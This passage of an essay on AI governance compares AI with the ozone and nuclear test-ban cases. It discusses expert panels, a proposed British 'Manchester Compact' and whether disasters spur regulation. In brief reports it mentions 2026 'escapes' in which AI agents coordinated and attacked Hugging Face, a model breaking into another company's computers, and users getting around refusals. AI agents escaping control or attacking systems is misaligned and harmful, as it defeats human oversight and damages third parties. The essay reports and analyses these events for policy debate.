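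The report brings the rival camps together. Kapoor belonged to the writing group, and Narayanan was a senior adviser, as was Geoffrey Hinton, who fears that AI could cause human extinction. This mix makes the report hard to dismiss as the work of alarmists or of industry. It may also explain why the contributors don't agree on a number for the risk of extinction.

The ozone panels had two further advantages. They reported to governments that had already signed a treaty and could tighten it at the next meeting, while the AI report goes to governments in general and makes no specific policy recommendations. The ozone layer also changed slowly enough for a review every four years, but AI changes so fast that even an annual report falls behind. The 2026 edition, published in February, relied on evidence from before December 2025. It concluded that current systems lacked the abilities needed for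 "loss of control", in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. The escapes that summer fell well short of this definition, but they were the most relevant evidence so far, and they happened after the report was published.

The United Nations has since set up a second panel, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Its *Preliminary Report*, released in July 2026, warns that governments need scientific evidence but may get it only after the chance to act has passed. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma". Governments faced a milder form of it over ozone. They signed the Montreal Protocol before anyone had proved what caused the ozone hole, but they could start with a partial cut in CFCs and correct it over decades. If AI systems begin to improve themselves, governments may have less time to correct their first attempt.

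Having two panels could also let governments choose which experts to quote, as national ozone reports did in the 1970s. But the two panels' subjects overlap only in part, because the *International AI Safety Report* has narrowed its scope to risks from the most advanced systems and leaves broader effects on society largely to the UN panel.

### The Manchester Compact

Britain hopes to turn shared assessments into an agreement. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out Burnham's plan for a "Manchester Compact", which he wants to reach while Britain presides over the G20 group of large economies in 2027. It has four aims:

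- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The treaties that worked required things that governments already knew how to do. In 1963 they moved their tests underground, and in 1987 they agreed to make less of certain gases. Governments don't yet know how to achieve the compact's first aim. Faisal (2026) reports in *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* that the institute's leaders told Burnham, in a letter he published the same day, that there are "no known methods" for making sure a model consistently acts as its developers intend. A government could promise to fund research toward the first aim, or to stop companies from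 building systems they can't control, but it can't promise that the aim will be achieved.

Reporting incidents and admitting outside experts are more like what earlier treaties required, but compliance would be hard to check. Scientists could detect a nuclear test in the atmosphere from another continent, and they later used downwind stations to trace banned CFCs to eastern China. Training an AI model leaves no such trace in the air, and satellite images can show a large data center but not what its computers are doing. Governments would have to let inspectors in, and disagreement over inspections kept underground tests out of the 1963 treaty.

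The best case for the compact is that treaties often start weak. In 1985, two years before the Montreal Protocol, countries signed the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, which committed them to little more than research and cooperation. It gave them a place to negotiate when the ozone hole appeared. Rival powers have also accepted principles on AI before. In 2023 the United States and China both agreed to the declaration from Britain's Bletchley Park summit, as Newswav's *Rishi Sunak announces agreement with tech firms to vet AI models* reported.

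Three years later, neither country has accepted binding international limits, so another statement of principles might add little. The Greek news site Enikos, summarizing a Politico article, says the obstacles to the compact include American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies and a tight timetable.

The order of events also differs from the ozone case. The United States banned most CFC sprays nine years before the treaty, and its manufacturers then wanted foreign competitors to face the same rules. Britain plans to seek international agreement first and pass its own AI law later, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). This order makes practical sense because most leading developers are American or Chinese, and a British law would have limited reach over them. But without a British law, no large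 company yet has a commercial reason to want other countries to adopt Britain's rules.

### A product with no substitute

Consumers gave up CFCs easily because other gases could replace them in spray deodorants and refrigerators. With AI, the benefit and the danger come from the same abilities. For example, Bengio and colleagues note that systems able to write useful software can also help create malware. Companies train their models to refuse harmful requests, which makes misuse harder, but users can still sometimes get around the refusals.

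Still, the ozone case may be more relevant than this suggests. The warnings about extinction concern systems more capable than today's. A limit on such systems would let people keep the chatbots they already use, just as the 1963 treaty let governments keep their weapons. They would forgo only benefits they have not yet had, which most people find easier than giving up something they already have. Someone with an incurable disease who hopes better AI will find a treatment could reasonably see it differently.

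AI companies would lose much more from a limit on AI than chemical companies lost from the limits on CFCs. CFCs were a small part of DuPont's business, while advanced models are nearly the whole business of OpenAI and Anthropic. The American government could also calculate that the benefits of the ozone treaty far exceeded its costs. Nobody can do the same calculation for a limit on AI, because the answer depends almost entirely on the chance of a catastrophe, which nobody knows.

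Without such a calculation, people argue about which harms are acceptable. *Altman sets AI's harm threshold as checking moves outward* (Linford, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told Politico that the world "should accept some bad things happening" in exchange for broad access to AI. Earl Ubell made a similar point about nuclear tests around 1959. Stanley Livingston answered that some of the people who bear the risk had no part in the decision, and this applies to AI too.

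### When the makers give the warning

In the earlier cases, the people responsible for a danger usually played it down. The AEC said nuclear tests were harmless, and DuPont called the ozone theory unproven. The heads of the leading AI companies have instead signed a statement that ranks AI alongside nuclear war as a risk. Some commentators treat this as an admission. In *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, oliritchie argues that the companies "freely admit" their products might cause extraordinary harm, and gives this as one reason for a law.

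Courts give extra weight to a statement that goes against the speaker's interest, on the theory that people rarely invent such things. But the rule applies only when the statement could hurt the speaker. A general warning that future AI could be very powerful may do a company little harm, and may even attract investors or lead to rules that hurt smaller competitors. Telling the public that one of its models broke into another company's computers is embarrassing and can lead to lawsuits. The specific disclosures therefore deserve more trust than the general warnings, although the warnings get more attention.

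A warning also loses force when the person who gives it carries on as before. DuPont's behavior in 1988 was easy to interpret because the company had said the evidence did not justify stopping, and it stopped when the evidence changed. AI executives say that the danger is grave and that they must keep building because others would build anyway. They may be sincere, but to a listener this looks the same as not believing the warning.

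The makers' double role also makes their reassurances less credible. A company that says its safeguards are adequate is judging a product it wants to sell. The AEC had this problem because it both promoted nuclear energy and regulated its safety, and in 1974 Congress split it into separate agencies. Independent testing would create a similar separation for AI, so people could believe good news about a model without having to trust the company that made it.

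### Waiting for a disaster

Some people who worry about extinction hope for a warning event, an AI disaster bad enough to make governments act but not irreversible. The political scientist Thomas Birkland calls sudden harms that seize public attention "focusing events", and his book *After Disaster* (1997) offers some support for this hope. After the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled oil off Alaska in 1989, Congress passed an oil pollution law that it had argued over for more than a decade.

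The earlier record is less encouraging, because people tend to learn only about the harm in front of them. After the Castle Bravo test, people around the world came to fear fallout, and the treaty that followed removed most of the fallout but left the weapons in place. People would probably draw an equally narrow lesson from an AI disaster. In November 2026 Britain's work and pensions ministry suffered a cyberattack, and Burnham said its speed and nature suggested that the attackers had used AI tools. He ordered a review of every department's defenses and promised a law requiring essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours. These are sensible responses to criminals who use AI, but they would do little about a system that acts on its own.

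People also draw opposite lessons from the same event, as they did from SARS and, on a much larger scale, from COVID-19. After an AI disaster, one side could blame the technology and the other could blame a careless company or a foreign government. Investigators might need months to establish the cause, and by then each side would have settled on its own explanation. A near miss could even reassure people, because it did no harm.

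The escapes of summer 2026 are a partial test. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #79*, report that OpenAI's agents communicated and collaborated before attacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and that members of Congress demanded urgent action. By December Congress had bills before it, but none had become law. Nobody died in the escapes, so they are only weak evidence about what would follow a deadly event.

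Warning events seem to help most when a suitable plan already exists. Astronomers had designed their search for large asteroids years before the scare over 1997 XF11, so NASA had a plan it could commit to. Negotiators already had a convention on ozone when the hole was discovered in 1985. A ready plan doesn't guarantee a good response, since the plan at hand during the 1976 swine flu scare was to vaccinate everyone. But it gives lawmakers something better to vote for than what they could write in the first week, while people are angry.

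The timing may not work out either. The forecasters in the 2026 survey thought a serious AI disaster more likely than not, but only by 2050. Suppose the median expert's 62% is spread evenly over the 24.5 years from the survey to the end of 2050. The chance of such an event in the first 4.5 years, by the end of 2030, is then:

1 − 0.38^(4.5 ÷ 24.5) ≈ 16%

The forecasters did not say that the risk is the same every year, so this is only a rough guide. Jacob Coxon wrote that people at the AI companies fear extinction by the end of the decade. On that timetable, the chance of a warning of this size coming first would be about one in six. Those who expect change to take decades, as Narayanan and Kapoor do, have more reason to think society can learn from smaller accidents.

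### The case against historical analogies

Some scholars doubt that people should reason about AI from earlier dangers. Mandel, for one, finds the analogies on both sides loose. The legal scholar Matthijs Maas collected dozens of analogies for AI in 2023 and found that each one favors a different policy. Comparing AI to a weapon suggests that governments should keep it from spreading, while comparing it to a public utility suggests that they should make sure everyone can get it.

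A similar objection applies to the table at the start of this section, which has too few cases to show which feature made the difference. Even if each of its seven questions had only a yes or no answer, there would be 128 possible combinations (2⁷), and the table contains six. Ozone had a vivid image, a cheap remedy and a trusted panel all at once, so a campaigner can credit the success to the image, an economist to the low cost, and a scientist to the panel.

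People are also bad at choosing analogies. In *Analogies at War* (1992), the political scientist Yuen Foong Khong found that the American leaders who decided to fight in Vietnam compared it to earlier conflicts, especially the Korean War, because of superficial similarities, and kept doing so after colleagues had pointed out important differences. The memory of the 1918 pandemic had much the same effect on the officials who planned the swine flu program.

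Analogies are hard to avoid, because anyone who thinks about a technology that doesn't exist yet has to start from something familiar. Narayanan and Kapoor reject comparisons with nuclear weapons, but they compare AI with electricity. Richard Neustadt, who had studied the swine flu affair, and the historian Ernest May proposed a more practical approach in *Thinking in Time* (1986). They advised officials to write down both the similarities and the differences between the present case and the past one, and then to ask what new facts would change their minds. They called this last step "Alexander's question", after the adviser who asked it in 1976 and got no answer.

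Both sides of the AI dispute could say what evidence would change their minds. People who expect AI to remain a normal technology could say how fast automated research would have to go before they worried, and people who expect catastrophe could say how many generations of more capable models would have to stay under control before they relaxed. Those models would have to be observed in conditions they could not tell from real use.
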